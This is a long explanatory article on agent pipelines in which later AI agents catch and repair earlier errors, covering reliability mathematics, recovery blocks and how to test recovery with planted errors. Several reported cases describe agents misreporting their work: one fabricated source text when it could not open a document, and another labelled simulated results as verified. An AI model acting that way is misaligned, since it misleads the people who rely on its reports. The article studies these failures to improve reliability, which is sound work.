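# Agent pipelines in which later AI agents detect and repair earlier mistakes

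## Agent pipelines, errors and repair

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. An agent is a language model that receives a task, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, and acts over one or more steps. Companies use these pipelines to write software, moderate content and extract data from documents. Every agent makes some mistakes, and because later agents build on earlier output, a mistake near the start can ruin all the work that follows. A later agent may also catch the mistake and fix it. Some builders of these systems now argue that how well a pipeline can repair mistakes matters more than how often each agent makes them.

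Usage of the word "agent" varies. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for those in which models follow a path that a programmer set in advance. The distinction is less clear in practice. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line, where the order of the stations is fixed but the worker at each one still makes decisions, and this comparison fits a pipeline fairly well.

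### A contract with a misread unit

Suppose a chemicals supplier uses three agents to automate its price quotes. The first reads a customer's contract and extracts the figures, the second calculates a price from them, and the third writes the offer. Each agent's place in the sequence is called a stage, and whatever one stage passes to the next is called a handoff. Earlier stages are called upstream and later ones downstream.

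A contract specifies 12,000 pounds of resin, but the first of three agents records the quantity as 12,000 kilograms. The second agent correctly multiplies that quantity by the price of €2.50 a kilogram to get €30,000, and the third writes the customer an offer for that amount. Since 12,000 pounds is about 5,440 kilograms, the price should have been about €13,600, so the first agent's mistake more than doubled the offer.

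*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies three terms from dependable computing to AI agents. A fault is the cause (here, the misreading), an error is the resulting wrong state (the "kg" in the record), and a failure is the point at which the system does not deliver what the user was promised (the offer in the customer's inbox). An error can be repaired before it leads to a failure. An error that remains in the final output is an escaped error.

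### Wrong but well-formed

When ordinary software crashes, it prints a message that often gives the line where the problem arose. The handoff in the example produces no such message. The quantity field contains a number and the unit field contains a real unit, so the second agent has no reason to stop.

Developers can require handoffs to follow a schema, a machine-readable list of fields and the values each may take. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this over free text, partly because a schema gives developers a place to attach logs and checks. But a schema only constrains form. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside the permitted list, but an incorrect "kg" would still pass because any sensible list of units includes it.

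*SilentProbe* (2026) measured how much a check of form misses in a related setting, the commercial web services that agents call as tools. The experimenters deliberately sent requests that broke the services' rules, across 27 vendors. None of the 111 violations of machine-checkable rules passed silently, but 44 of the 61 violations of rules that appeared only in the documentation's prose did. Nearly all of the reported errors came from an automatic validator in front of the vendors' services, and the validator could enforce only the rules in the schema.

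A required format can even hide that an agent never did its job. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen, that was meant to extract values from technical datasheets. A setting that forced its answers into the right format also blocked it from calling the tools it needed to open the document. The model still returned a value in that format, along with invented source text. The value happened to be right, so it passed an accuracy check, and only the log of tool calls exposed the problem.

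Later agents may accept an earlier agent's mistake without questioning it. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks. They argue that a human colleague might have questioned the number, while a language-model agent typically takes it as a premise. The example is an illustration and isn't based on data. For *AgentAsk*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), human annotators classified the handoff errors in 824 execution logs. The largest class, at 36.8%, was distorted intermediate results that later agents reuse without scrutiny, such as unit mistakes. Missing details made up 29.1%, and names or references that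 meant different things to different agents made up 27.3%. The rest were tasks given to an agent without the right skill.

*Handoff Debt* (2026), which studied coding agents that take over interrupted work, found the same trust in some of its failures, where successors followed a predecessor's interpretation down an unproductive path instead of rechecking the code. It recommends treating a handoff as evidence to verify. It also describes a task in which the successor succeeded with a free-form summary but failed with structured notes, because the notes left it unclear whether the earlier work had passed its checks.

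### The repair loop

A repair loop has five steps: detect the error, locate its source, repair it, check again, and then stop or escalate to a person.

To detect the misread unit, an agent or program has to compare "12,000 kg" with another source, such as the contract or the customer's previous orders. The evidence needed to catch an error is often already available. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections, and in 68 of them the log contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was looking for as verified. However, an AI model annotated the runs without a human check on its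 agreement, and a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that agents rescued.

The source of an error is hard to locate because the symptom appears somewhere else. A salesperson who notices that €30,000 is too much will first suspect the calculation, which is correct. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes a real case, though Sentry sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the problem. A Sentry developer built one agent to argue for a technical proposal, one to argue against it and a third to weigh the two briefs. The third agent's verdicts kept leaning to one side because a search tool returned thin results to the second agent, which therefore wrote a thin brief. Every step in the log had the status "ok", and the developer found the fault only by reading the tool outputs one by one. Even people looking for the decisive mistake often place it too late. In 37 of the 88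 runs where they could compare, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the error earlier than the human annotators' "decisive step".

A repair then has to correct the source of the error and everything that depends on it. Correcting only the price in the offer leaves "kg" in the record, from which it can pass into the delivery note. Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw a system detect that it was going in circles and make a new plan that kept the false belief behind the circling. No response in their sample removed the wrong state entirely, and four removed part of it. Repair also depends on how well the error message identifies the problem. In the *SilentProbe* tests, the validator's rejections named the offending field and listed its legal values, whereas the vendors' own rejections consisted of "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent had to guess what to change.

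The check after the repair is needed because a repair can introduce new errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) counts a "repair" when an agent corrects an error from a preceding stage and a "harm" when it introduces an error into correct work. For example, an agent checking for mixed-up units might wrongly change a contract that did specify kilograms.

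Anthropic advises developers to set a quality threshold and a maximum number of review rounds in advance, because otherwise a reviewing agent can keep finding small faults long after the work has stopped improving. More rounds won't settle some disputes. If a contract uses pounds on one page and kilograms on another, someone has to ask the customer which is correct.

### Where repair can sit

A gate is a check that work must pass before it moves on. The cheapest gate is a few lines of ordinary code, which add almost no delay but would let "kg" through. Another agent that can read the contract could catch the error, but using it as a gate adds a model call and a delay to every contract, including those the first agent read correctly. To limit this overhead, Lin and colleagues trained a small module to ask an agent a brief question only when a handoff looked doubtful. They report accuracy gains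 of up to 4.69%, with less than 10% added to delay and cost. Gates can also delay work by creating a queue. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how a single agent at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, merged the work of hundreds of others and held everything up until the team removed it.

The alternative is to put a single reviewer at the end of the pipeline, which often takes fewer model calls. This comparison assumes that every call costs the same and that a check always catches the misread unit. The three-agent pipeline with a checking agent at each of its two handoffs needs five calls when all goes well, and seven when the first agent has to redo its extraction and have it checked again. With one reviewer at the end, it needs four calls when all goes well and eight when the unit is wrong, because all three stages and the review must run again. The handoff checks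 save calls only if the first agent misreads the unit in more than half of the contracts.

So the case for early gates has to rest on what they catch, and *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) argues for them on that basis. In its pipelines, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end when nobody checked, and 58.4% survived when the only check came at the end. The paper explains that each stage had summarised and reworded the material until the information needed to test the original claim was gone. A reviewer would have the same difficulty with an offer that contains only a total price, and could check it more easily with the contract as well.

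Rollback means returning to a saved state from before the error and running again from there. Saving states takes some storage, and going back discards all work done after the saved point, including good work. Rollback suits accidents better than misjudgements. From reading logs, without rerunning the systems, Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a rerun would repeat it. Rollback also can't undo effects outside the system. If the supplier has already emailed an offer with the wrong price, the customer will still have it after every agent is restored to its state of that morning.

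A periodic clean-up checks the whole product at intervals, without holding up individual pieces of work. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes one at OpenAI for a software product written entirely by AI agents. At first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up the agents' work by hand. It then wrote its standards into the code repository and set background agents to look for deviations and propose small corrections. Each sweep uses computation even when nothing is wrong, and an error stays in place until the next sweep. Other agents may copy it in the meantime, as Lopopolo says they do. This delay may be tolerable for code that has not yet reached its users, but a supplier that checked its offers once a month would find the €30,000 quotation after the customer had gone elsewhere.

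### Three versions of the claim

The claim that repair matters more than error rates circulates in three versions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

1. **A long pipeline without repair fails even with good agents.** The reasoning is that small error rates compound: an article from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, calculates that ten agents in a row, each right 98% of the time, are all right only about 82% of the time. Evidence on this version has to show what happens to accuracy as unchecked pipelines grow longer.

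2. **Adding repair usually buys more than lowering error rates.** The same article holds that better individual agents do very little for the whole system while errors pass unchecked from one to the next. This is a comparison, so a test needs both sides of it. The supplier could spend the same money on a better model for reading contracts or on a second agent to check the first one's reading, and would have to count the escaped errors under each arrangement.

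3. **A system should knowingly let some errors through and fix them later.** Lopopolo puts the reason in a phrase, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and at Cursor Lin suggests that an efficient system may accept a small, steady error rate and make a final round of fixes before release. Here the advice concerns timing, and it depends on how much harm an error does before its repair. A supplier could accept the first two versions and still refuse to send out an unchecked offer.

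## What reliability theory says about preventing and repairing errors

Engineers have long had to choose between better parts and better repair, and some of their mathematics applies directly to agent pipelines. The simplest case is a pipeline that repairs nothing. Let e be the error rate, the chance that a stage turns correct input into wrong output. If n stages each have this error rate and err independently, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, a formula known as the product rule or Lusser's law. With ten stages and a 5% error rate, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the outputs are wrong. A lower error rate only postpones the problem. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 1%, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at the 69th step.

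*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to chains of agents under attack and lists its assumptions: the agents err independently, they all have the same error rate, and no agent compensates for an earlier one's mistake. If later agents sometimes compensate, the formula gives an upper limit on the share of wrong results. The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose all the agents fail on the same 5% of tasks and succeed on the rest. A chain of ten agents then still gets 95% of the tasks right.

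### Adding a repair rate

Now suppose that stages can also fix what they receive. The repair rate, r, is the chance that a stage turns wrong input into correct output. If x is the share of work that is wrong before a stage, the share afterwards is

x′ = x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e

The first term is wrong work that the stage failed to repair, and the second is correct work that it spoiled. The share stops changing when a stage repairs as much as it spoils, so that xr = (1 − x)e. This happens at

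x = e/(e + r)

With an error rate of 5% and a repair rate of 40%, the share of wrong work levels off at 11.1% as the pipeline gets longer. The table shows the share of wrong outputs at several pipeline lengths, starting from correct input.

| Error rate | Repair rate | 1 stage | 3 stages | 10 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 22.4% | 71.8% |
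| 5% | 40% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

In this model, halving the error rate and doubling the repair rate both lower the long-run share to 5.9%, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A change of one percentage point has a larger effect when it is made to the error rate than to the repair rate. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% lowers the share as much as raising the repair rate from 40% to 50%.

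In a short pipeline, preventing errors works slightly better than repairing them, because no later stage can repair the last stage's errors. With three stages, halving the error rate leaves 4.8% of outputs wrong, while doubling the repair rate leaves 5.9% wrong.

The case for repair has to rest on something else, and there are two candidates. One is that without repair, almost all outputs of a long enough pipeline end up wrong. Halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% only moves the point at which most outputs are wrong from the 14th stage to the 28th. Any repair at all puts a limit on the share of wrong outputs, though that limit can still be far too high. If stages repair errors only as often as they make them, half of the outputs end up wrong.

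The choice between preventing and repairing errors may also depend on how much effort each improvement takes. A team that already uses the best available model may find it hard to halve its error rate but easy to give a reviewer access to the original contract. A team with three reviewers and a vague task description would probably find it easier to prevent errors than to improve review. Teams can't use the formula to determine which improvement is easier for them.

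O'Reilly's article models repair differently, as a gate after each agent that catches some share of its errors. An agent that is right 98% of the time, with a gate that catches 90% of its errors, becomes 99.8% reliable, and ten such agents in a row are all right 98.0% of the time. The model assumes that every error the gate catches gets fixed and that the gate never rejects good work. It also assumes that later stages can't fix an error the gate misses, so the product rule still applies and reliability falls with each stage, though more slowly than without gates. After 347 stages, most outputs would be wrong.

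### Where the model is too simple

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same equation to a single model that revises its own answer over several rounds. The two rates can differ between questions but stay constant across rounds. Theory for whole pipelines is less developed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that extending classical majority-voting results to sequential pipelines requires new theoretical frameworks.

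Constant rates are a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the agent, or the edits that failed may have been harder. Either way, a single average repair rate would be inaccurate both before and after a failed edit. Rates also depend partly on the mix of requests the system receives, so *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives each agent a range of failure probabilities and calculates a range for the whole system.

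The model also treats all errors as one kind, so it can greatly underestimate how many outputs are wrong when some kinds are never repaired. Suppose a pipeline makes two kinds of error, each at 2.5% per stage, and repairs 80% of the first kind and none of the second. Its average repair rate is 40%, so the formula predicts that 11.1% of outputs will be wrong. But the second kind accumulates with each stage, so about 25% of outputs are wrong after ten stages and 73% after fifty. A format checker that fixes missing fields but does not detect misread units would produce this pattern.

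A reviewing agent affects both rates, because it can spoil good work as well as repair bad work. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when most answers are already right, a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate.

### Uptime and repair time

The formula for the long-run share of wrong work has an older counterpart in the study of computer hardware. Availability is the share of time that a system is working, and Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, defines it as

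availability = MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. In Patterson's example, a group of disks with a shared power supply and fan fails once every 55,555 hours on average and takes a day to repair. It is available about 99.96% of the time, which means just under four hours of downtime a year. Parts that last twice as long would halve the downtime, and so would a repair in twelve hours. This is the same symmetry as before. A system that fails at a rate of 1/MTTF and recovers at a rate of 1/MTTR is down for a share e/(e + r) of the time.

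Even so, David Patterson and his colleagues used the formula to argue for faster repair in their recovery-oriented computing project, which ran at Berkeley and Stanford from 2001 to 2006. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) starts from the premise that hardware, software and people will inevitably fail in ways nobody anticipated. According to *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a summary by Armando Fox, one of the project's leaders, most earlier work had tried to make failures rarer, and the project's researchers wanted to see what shortening repairs could do.

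The formula favors neither rarer failures nor faster repair, but Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), gave several other reasons to focus on repair. Repair times are easier to verify than times to failure. Manufacturers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years for their disks, which few customers could test, while even slow repairs of commercial databases took days. More than half of outages came from operators' mistakes, which better hardware would not prevent. Short outages also do less harm to a company's reputation. In April 2002, a 280-minute outage affected most of eBay's services. Fox calculated that one six-minute outage a week would have meant the same availability, but probably would not have made the news.

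Fox described the evidence from internet companies as "numerous if currently anecdotal successes". The project's later work was more cautious about repair. Candea, Brown and colleagues warned in *Recovery-oriented computing* (2004) that recovery can also fail, and they recommended several lines of defence.

Unlike a server outage, a misread unit can go unnoticed for weeks. Its repair time must therefore include the time taken to discover it, which a quick restart does not shorten.

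Fox also points out that a fast enough repair in one layer of a system looks like a lower failure rate in the layer above. If the supplier's second agent corrects "kg" to "lb" before calculating the price, the pipeline has repaired an error, but the customer sees only a supplier that makes fewer mistakes. Whether an improvement counts as prevention or repair therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

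### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes fail. The lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), first considered a memory component that stores a yes or a no and has a small chance of flipping the stored value in each cycle. The value eventually becomes as likely to be wrong as right. The equation above gives the same result, since a component that flips at random corrects a wrong value as often as it spoils a right one. Gács (1986) stated the general requirement that a computer must actively maintain any information it stores.

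Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a machine and take the majority of their answers. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong together only 2.8% of the time. But the component that takes the vote is unreliable as well. If it fails with probability ε and each copy with probability η, the chance of a wrong result is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

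With a voter that fails 1% of the time, the 2.8% becomes 3.7%. Repeating the process at every step keeps the error under control only if the voter fails less than one sixth of the time. Above that limit, the voters add errors faster than they remove them, and the error rate drifts towards 50%. Below it, the error rate settles somewhat above the voter's own. For example, a voter that fails 8% of the time gives a final error rate of about 10%. The one-sixth limit applies to the most favourable arrangement. Von Neumann's proof that the method works in any network requires components that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

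The method was also impractical, because each further step in a calculation tripled the number of components needed. A calculation of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many, a factor he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

His second remedy replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and as "no" if at most 7% are. The components that compute degrade the signal slightly, so they are followed by others that only restore it. These mix the wires at random and take majorities among small groups, which brings a bundle with a few wrong wires closer to agreement. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, and one of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. Von Neumann calculated that the machines he had in mind would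 need bundles of roughly 20,000 wires, which he judged impractical with the technology of the time.

Running 20,000 copies of an agent is impractical, but two of his results carry over to agent pipelines. First, repair works only if the components doing it are above a threshold of reliability. Reviewers make errors too, so a team can't fully substitute repair for a low error rate. Second, the final output can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it, unless the system spreads its answer over many components, as the bundles do.

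His method needs errors to be independent, which is why the wires have to be mixed at random. *More Agents, More Reliable?* gives the simplest example of what happens when errors aren't independent. Copying the last agent in a pipeline can't correct an earlier agent's mistake, because every copy receives it. Three pricing agents that all read "12,000 kg" will all answer €30,000. Von Neumann's components could only count votes, because each wire carried just a yes or a no, but an agent can also check the contract itself.

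### Recovery blocks

Voting among identical copies of a program does little against a design mistake, since every copy contains it. In 1975 the computer scientist Brian Randell proposed the recovery block for such cases. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes the aim as coping with leftover design errors as well as occasional hardware faults.

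A recovery block works as follows.

1. The system records what it needs to return to its present state.
2. It runs the preferred routine.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternative routine, preferably a simpler one, then applies the same test again.
5. If every alternative fails, the whole block counts as failed, and any larger block that contains it tries to recover in the same way.

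The test does not have to prove that the result is correct. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, gives the example of a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed, which takes less computation than checking that they are the same numbers. A faulty routine that turned 5 and 1 into 3 and 3 would pass.

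Melliar-Smith calculated how much such blocks improve reliability, assuming that routines and tests fail independently. Once there are two routines, adding more makes almost no difference to the chance of an undetected error. That chance depends mainly on how often the test misses an error, because the system calls an alternative only after the test rejects a result. Nested blocks need stricter tests. If a block contains ten smaller ones, its test has to miss fewer than one error in ten to keep the errors they let through from accumulating. For agents, this suggests improving the check before adding a fourth or fifth attempt.

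An experiment with a modern relative of the recovery block gives some support to this. The system in *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) saved a snapshot of each agent's work, used a monitoring model to judge the output, and reran the agent from the snapshot when the monitor found a fault. It also showed the agent what had gone wrong so that it would not repeat the mistake, whereas a recovery block hides the failure from the next routine. The experiment used two small open-weight models (8 billion parameters each). When Llama 3.1 monitored its own work, average scores on four benchmarks were 0.6% higher than those of an existing multi-agent system. When Qwen3 monitored Llama, they were 9.5% higher. The rerun procedure was the same, so the difference came from the monitor. But Qwen3 was both a different model and a stronger one, and the results don't show which of these helped.

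Melliar-Smith also found that a recovery block does nothing if a fault affects both the routines and the test. Thorough checking before a program goes into service mostly removes the faults that tests can find, so most of the remaining faults are ones a recovery block would also miss. He concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make flight-control software safe enough. His finding undermines the idea that a team can adjust error rate and repair rate separately. Better agents may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch, particularly for reviewers that tend to miss the same errors as the agents.

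Going back to a saved state is also harder when several processes exchange messages. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) recall what they named the domino effect, in which a single error makes several processes lose all ability to recover because they did not coordinate their saved states. Suppose the supplier's first agent returns to its state from an hour ago, before it sent a message that the pricing agent has since acted on. The pricing agent must then go back too, and so must any agent that used its price.

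### A backlog of defects

Software keeps growing, unlike a price quote, which is finished once it goes out. Some agents add defects to the software while others remove them. For a product like this, the number of defects present at any time is a more useful measure than the share of wrong outputs.

Suppose new defects arrive at a rate of λ a day, and each existing defect has a chance μ of getting fixed on any given day. The backlog B then changes by λ − μB a day and settles at

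B = λ/μ

With 20 new defects a day and a 25% daily chance that each one gets fixed, the backlog settles at 80. Either halving the number of new defects or doubling the chance of a fix reduces it to 40, so the symmetry holds here too. A constant backlog may be what Cursor's Lin means by a small, steady error rate.

But this assumes that repair effort grows with the backlog. At 80 defects, a 25% daily chance of repairing each one means 20 fixes a day, enough to match the 20 new defects. If the agents can manage only 15 fixes, the backlog grows by 5 defects a day, to 150 after a month and about 1,800 after a year. Making each fix better or more thorough doesn't help unless it also raises the daily total. The team has to get the number of new defects below the number it can fix, either by preventing more defects or by increasing how many it can fix each day.

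Fixes can also introduce new defects. If each fix creates b new ones on average, removing one original defect takes 1 fix, then b more for the defects it created, then b² for the next round, and so on. The total is

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

When one fix in five creates a new defect (b = 0.2), each original defect requires an average of 1.25 fixes. That rises to 2 when half of fixes create a new defect, and to 10 when nine in ten do. If b is 1 or more, the number of fixes grows without limit and the repair process never finishes. With 20 new defects a day and b at 0.5, the team needs capacity for 40 fixes a day to keep the backlog from growing. A team whose backlog is rising might therefore gain more from testing its fixes than from adding agents to fix defects faster.

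### Damage before repair

The analysis so far assumes that a repair removes every effect of the error. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption in a three-state model, where a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has probability q of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has probability r of recovering and d of failing permanently.

If an error causes damage at rate d and is repaired at rate r, the chance that it causes damage before it is repaired is d/(d + r). As an illustration, Wang and colleagues set q, the rate at which errors arise, to 3% per step and d to 5%. Without repair, every error eventually leads to failure, and a run lasts 53 steps on average. With a repair rate of 40%, 11.1% of errors cause damage before they are repaired, and the average run lasts 320 steps.

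They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the repair rate. That is true as long as the other two rates stay fixed, but in the same model, preventing errors helps about as much as repairing them. Doubling the repair rate to 80% extends the average run to 587 steps, and halving the chance of an error extends it to 620. The model does show that early detection is important. Wang and colleagues cite a collection of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late, leaving errors a long time to do damage.

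When an error does some of its damage at once, halving the number of errors saves more than halving the time it takes to repair them. Suppose the chemicals supplier sends out 20 wrong offers a month. Each costs it €500 in lost trust as soon as the customer reads it, and another €100 for every day until someone corrects it, which takes ten days on average. The total is €30,000 a month. Halving the number of wrong offers would reduce this to €15,000, while correcting them twice as fast would reduce it to €20,000. Even immediate correction would leave €10,000. Repairing an offer before it goes out avoids the whole cost, so the supplier has to focus its repair effort there for errors of this kind.

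## How to measure whether a pipeline recovers

Final accuracy doesn't show whether a pipeline rarely errs or repairs its errors well. Suppose two pipelines have ten stages each. In one, each stage errs 0.6% of the time and never repairs anything. In the other, each stage errs 5% of the time but repairs 80% of the wrong work it receives. By the equation for error and repair rates given earlier, both get about 94% of their outputs right. An evaluator can tell them apart by putting a wrong value into the first stage's output on every task. The pipeline without repair then gets nothing right, while the other still gets about 94% right.

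Tests of recovery therefore use planted errors, which experimenters insert on purpose so that they know what is wrong and where.

### The test procedure

1. Choose tasks with answers that a person or program can check, and run the pipeline on them with nothing planted (a clean run). Save what every stage receives and produces.
2. Choose a stage and an error, such as changing "lb" to "kg" in the first agent's record, and note the correct value.
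3. Run the same tasks again with the error in place and everything else unchanged, including the models, the instructions and the limit on retries.
4. Compare the two sets of records stage by stage to find where the error disappeared, or whether it reached the final output.
5. Give the same tasks to a single agent that does the whole job.

The last step shows whether the pipeline is worth having. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* that one direct model call beat their four-stage pipeline on three of four models before they planted any error.

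The software that plants errors can itself disturb a run, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, sent their clean runs through the same interception code, which passed the messages on unchanged. They also compared each original message with the one delivered to check that the error had been planted, because a run may stop before the error is due, in which case it cannot be used to measure recovery.

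Experimenters also have to decide what to do with tasks the system fails even without a planted error. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted errors only in tasks that the same agent had already solved without one. This keeps ordinary failures out of the results, but it means each model is tested on a different set of tasks, so they also compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. Selecting tasks this way also removes the hardest ones, where recovery may be worst.

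Finally, the agents must not be able to see which errors are planted. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that records a trace, a structured log of every step, and labels each planted fault in it. The labels help the experimenter, but a reviewing agent with access to the trace could read them too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests whether faults can be identified from 275 traces without such labels.

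### What to count

Suppose the chemicals supplier tests a reviewing agent on 200 contract records with a planted error and on 200 correct ones. The reviewer flags 120 of the planted errors and correctly repairs 90. It also introduces errors into 12 of the correct records.

| Measure | Definition | Supplier's result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors flagged, divided by all planted errors | 120/200 = 60% |
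| Repair rate | Planted errors corrected, divided by all planted errors | 90/200 = 45% |
| Harm rate | Correct records spoiled, divided by all correct records reviewed | 12/200 = 6% |
| Escaped errors | Errors still present in the final output | 110 planted, 12 new |
| Time to detection | Time or number of steps from the error to the first flag | – |
| Time to repair | Time or number of steps from the error to its full correction | – |
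| Cost per repaired error | Extra cost of review on all tasks, divided by errors repaired | – |

The repair rate should be the share of all 200 planted errors that the reviewer fixed. Dividing by only the 120 errors it flagged would give 75%, but would leave out the 80 it missed. Detection and repair should also be counted separately because either can happen without the other. The reviewer flagged 30 errors but didn't fix them. In other pipelines, a later agent may rebuild the right value from the original contract without noticing that the record was wrong.

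He et al. show that a single failure rate can hide different kinds of failure. In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agents were recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated the change as made. In 17 of those runs it had already seen the unchanged reservation, in 27 it looked only after relying on the false report, and in 57 it never looked. These failures need different fixes, because an agent that ignores evidence needs better judgement, while one that never looks may only need an instruction to check.

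An agent can correct its belief without repairing the effects of its mistake. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end, but it had already acted on it. If the agent has told a customer that a flight is changed, time to repair should include the time until someone tells the customer the truth.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gives figures for calculating the extra tool calls needed per recovery, from tests on older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o). One type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults and made an average of 1.2 extra calls per fault, or about 1.5 per recovery. Another type, which also wrote reflections on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 faults with an average of 1.8 extra calls per fault, or about 2.7 per recovery. The per-recovery figures include calls made in failed attempts. For a reviewer that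 checks every task, the measure must also include the reviews that found nothing.

### Matched retention

A pipeline's overall recovery is easiest to express as

matched retention = accuracy with the planted error / accuracy of the same pipeline without it

Matched retention is the number of tasks a pipeline solves with a planted error, divided by the number the same pipeline solves without it. A value of 1 means that the error did not reduce the number of tasks solved, and a value of 0 means that the pipeline solved none with the error. Bu and colleagues tested pipelines on 120 math word problems, with a wrong intermediate result planted at the first stage. One pipeline ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and included a grounded reviewer, meaning one that could see the original problem. It solved 50 problems with the planted error and 52 without it, so its matched retention was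 0.96.

They also divided the same 50 by the score of a different pipeline, whose reviewer was blind (it saw only the previous stage's output). That pipeline solved just 8 problems with no error planted, so the ratio was 6.25. As Bu and colleagues point out, this only reflects how bad the other pipeline was. Reading it as retention would imply that a planted error made the system six times more accurate.

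The problem is less obvious when a team divides by the accuracy of the pipeline it used before adding a repair measure. On the same model, Bu and colleagues gave the three later stages the original problem, and the pipeline solved 44 problems despite the planted error. The unchanged pipeline had solved 24 with no planted error, so the ratio is 1.83. This ratio can help a team decide whether to adopt the change, but it combines recovery with a general improvement. The changed pipeline solved 46 problems with no planted error, so its matched retention was again 0.96.

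Matched retention can mislead too, so a report should also give the accuracies with and without the error. The pipeline that retained 96% of its accuracy solved only 44 of the 120 problems with the error and 46 without it, while a single call to the same model solved 62. The ratio can also fall while the system improves. On the larger Qwen3-14B, giving the original problem to two stages after the error instead of one raised the number solved from 64 to 72 with the error and from 84 to 104 without it, so matched retention fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

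A retention near 1 may also mean that the error was harmless. On a yes-or-no question, for example, an agent with a wrong intermediate result can still answer correctly by luck. Experimenters can check for this by planting the same error in a version of the pipeline that can't repair it. If accuracy doesn't drop there, they can't use that error to measure recovery.

### When a reviewer does more harm than good

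The supplier's reviewer repairs 45% of wrong records and spoils 6% of correct ones. Its net effect depends on how many records are wrong to begin with. If the upstream agent gets 10% of 1,000 records wrong, the reviewer repairs 45 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 54 of the 900 correct ones. The supplier ends up with 109 wrong records, up from 100 without review.

Let p be the upstream error rate, r the repair rate and h the harm rate. The reviewer helps only if it repairs more than it spoils:

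pr > (1 − p)h

Solving for p gives the break-even upstream error rate:

p = h/(h + r) = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45) = 11.8%

This is the same expression as the long-run share of wrong work in a pipeline, with the harm rate as the reviewer's error rate. A reviewer moves the share of wrong work towards its break-even point, so review lowers a share that starts above that point and raises one that starts below it. The table shows the effect on 1,000 records, rounded to whole numbers. Its last column gives the harm rate at which the reviewer would break even if its repair rate stayed at 45%.

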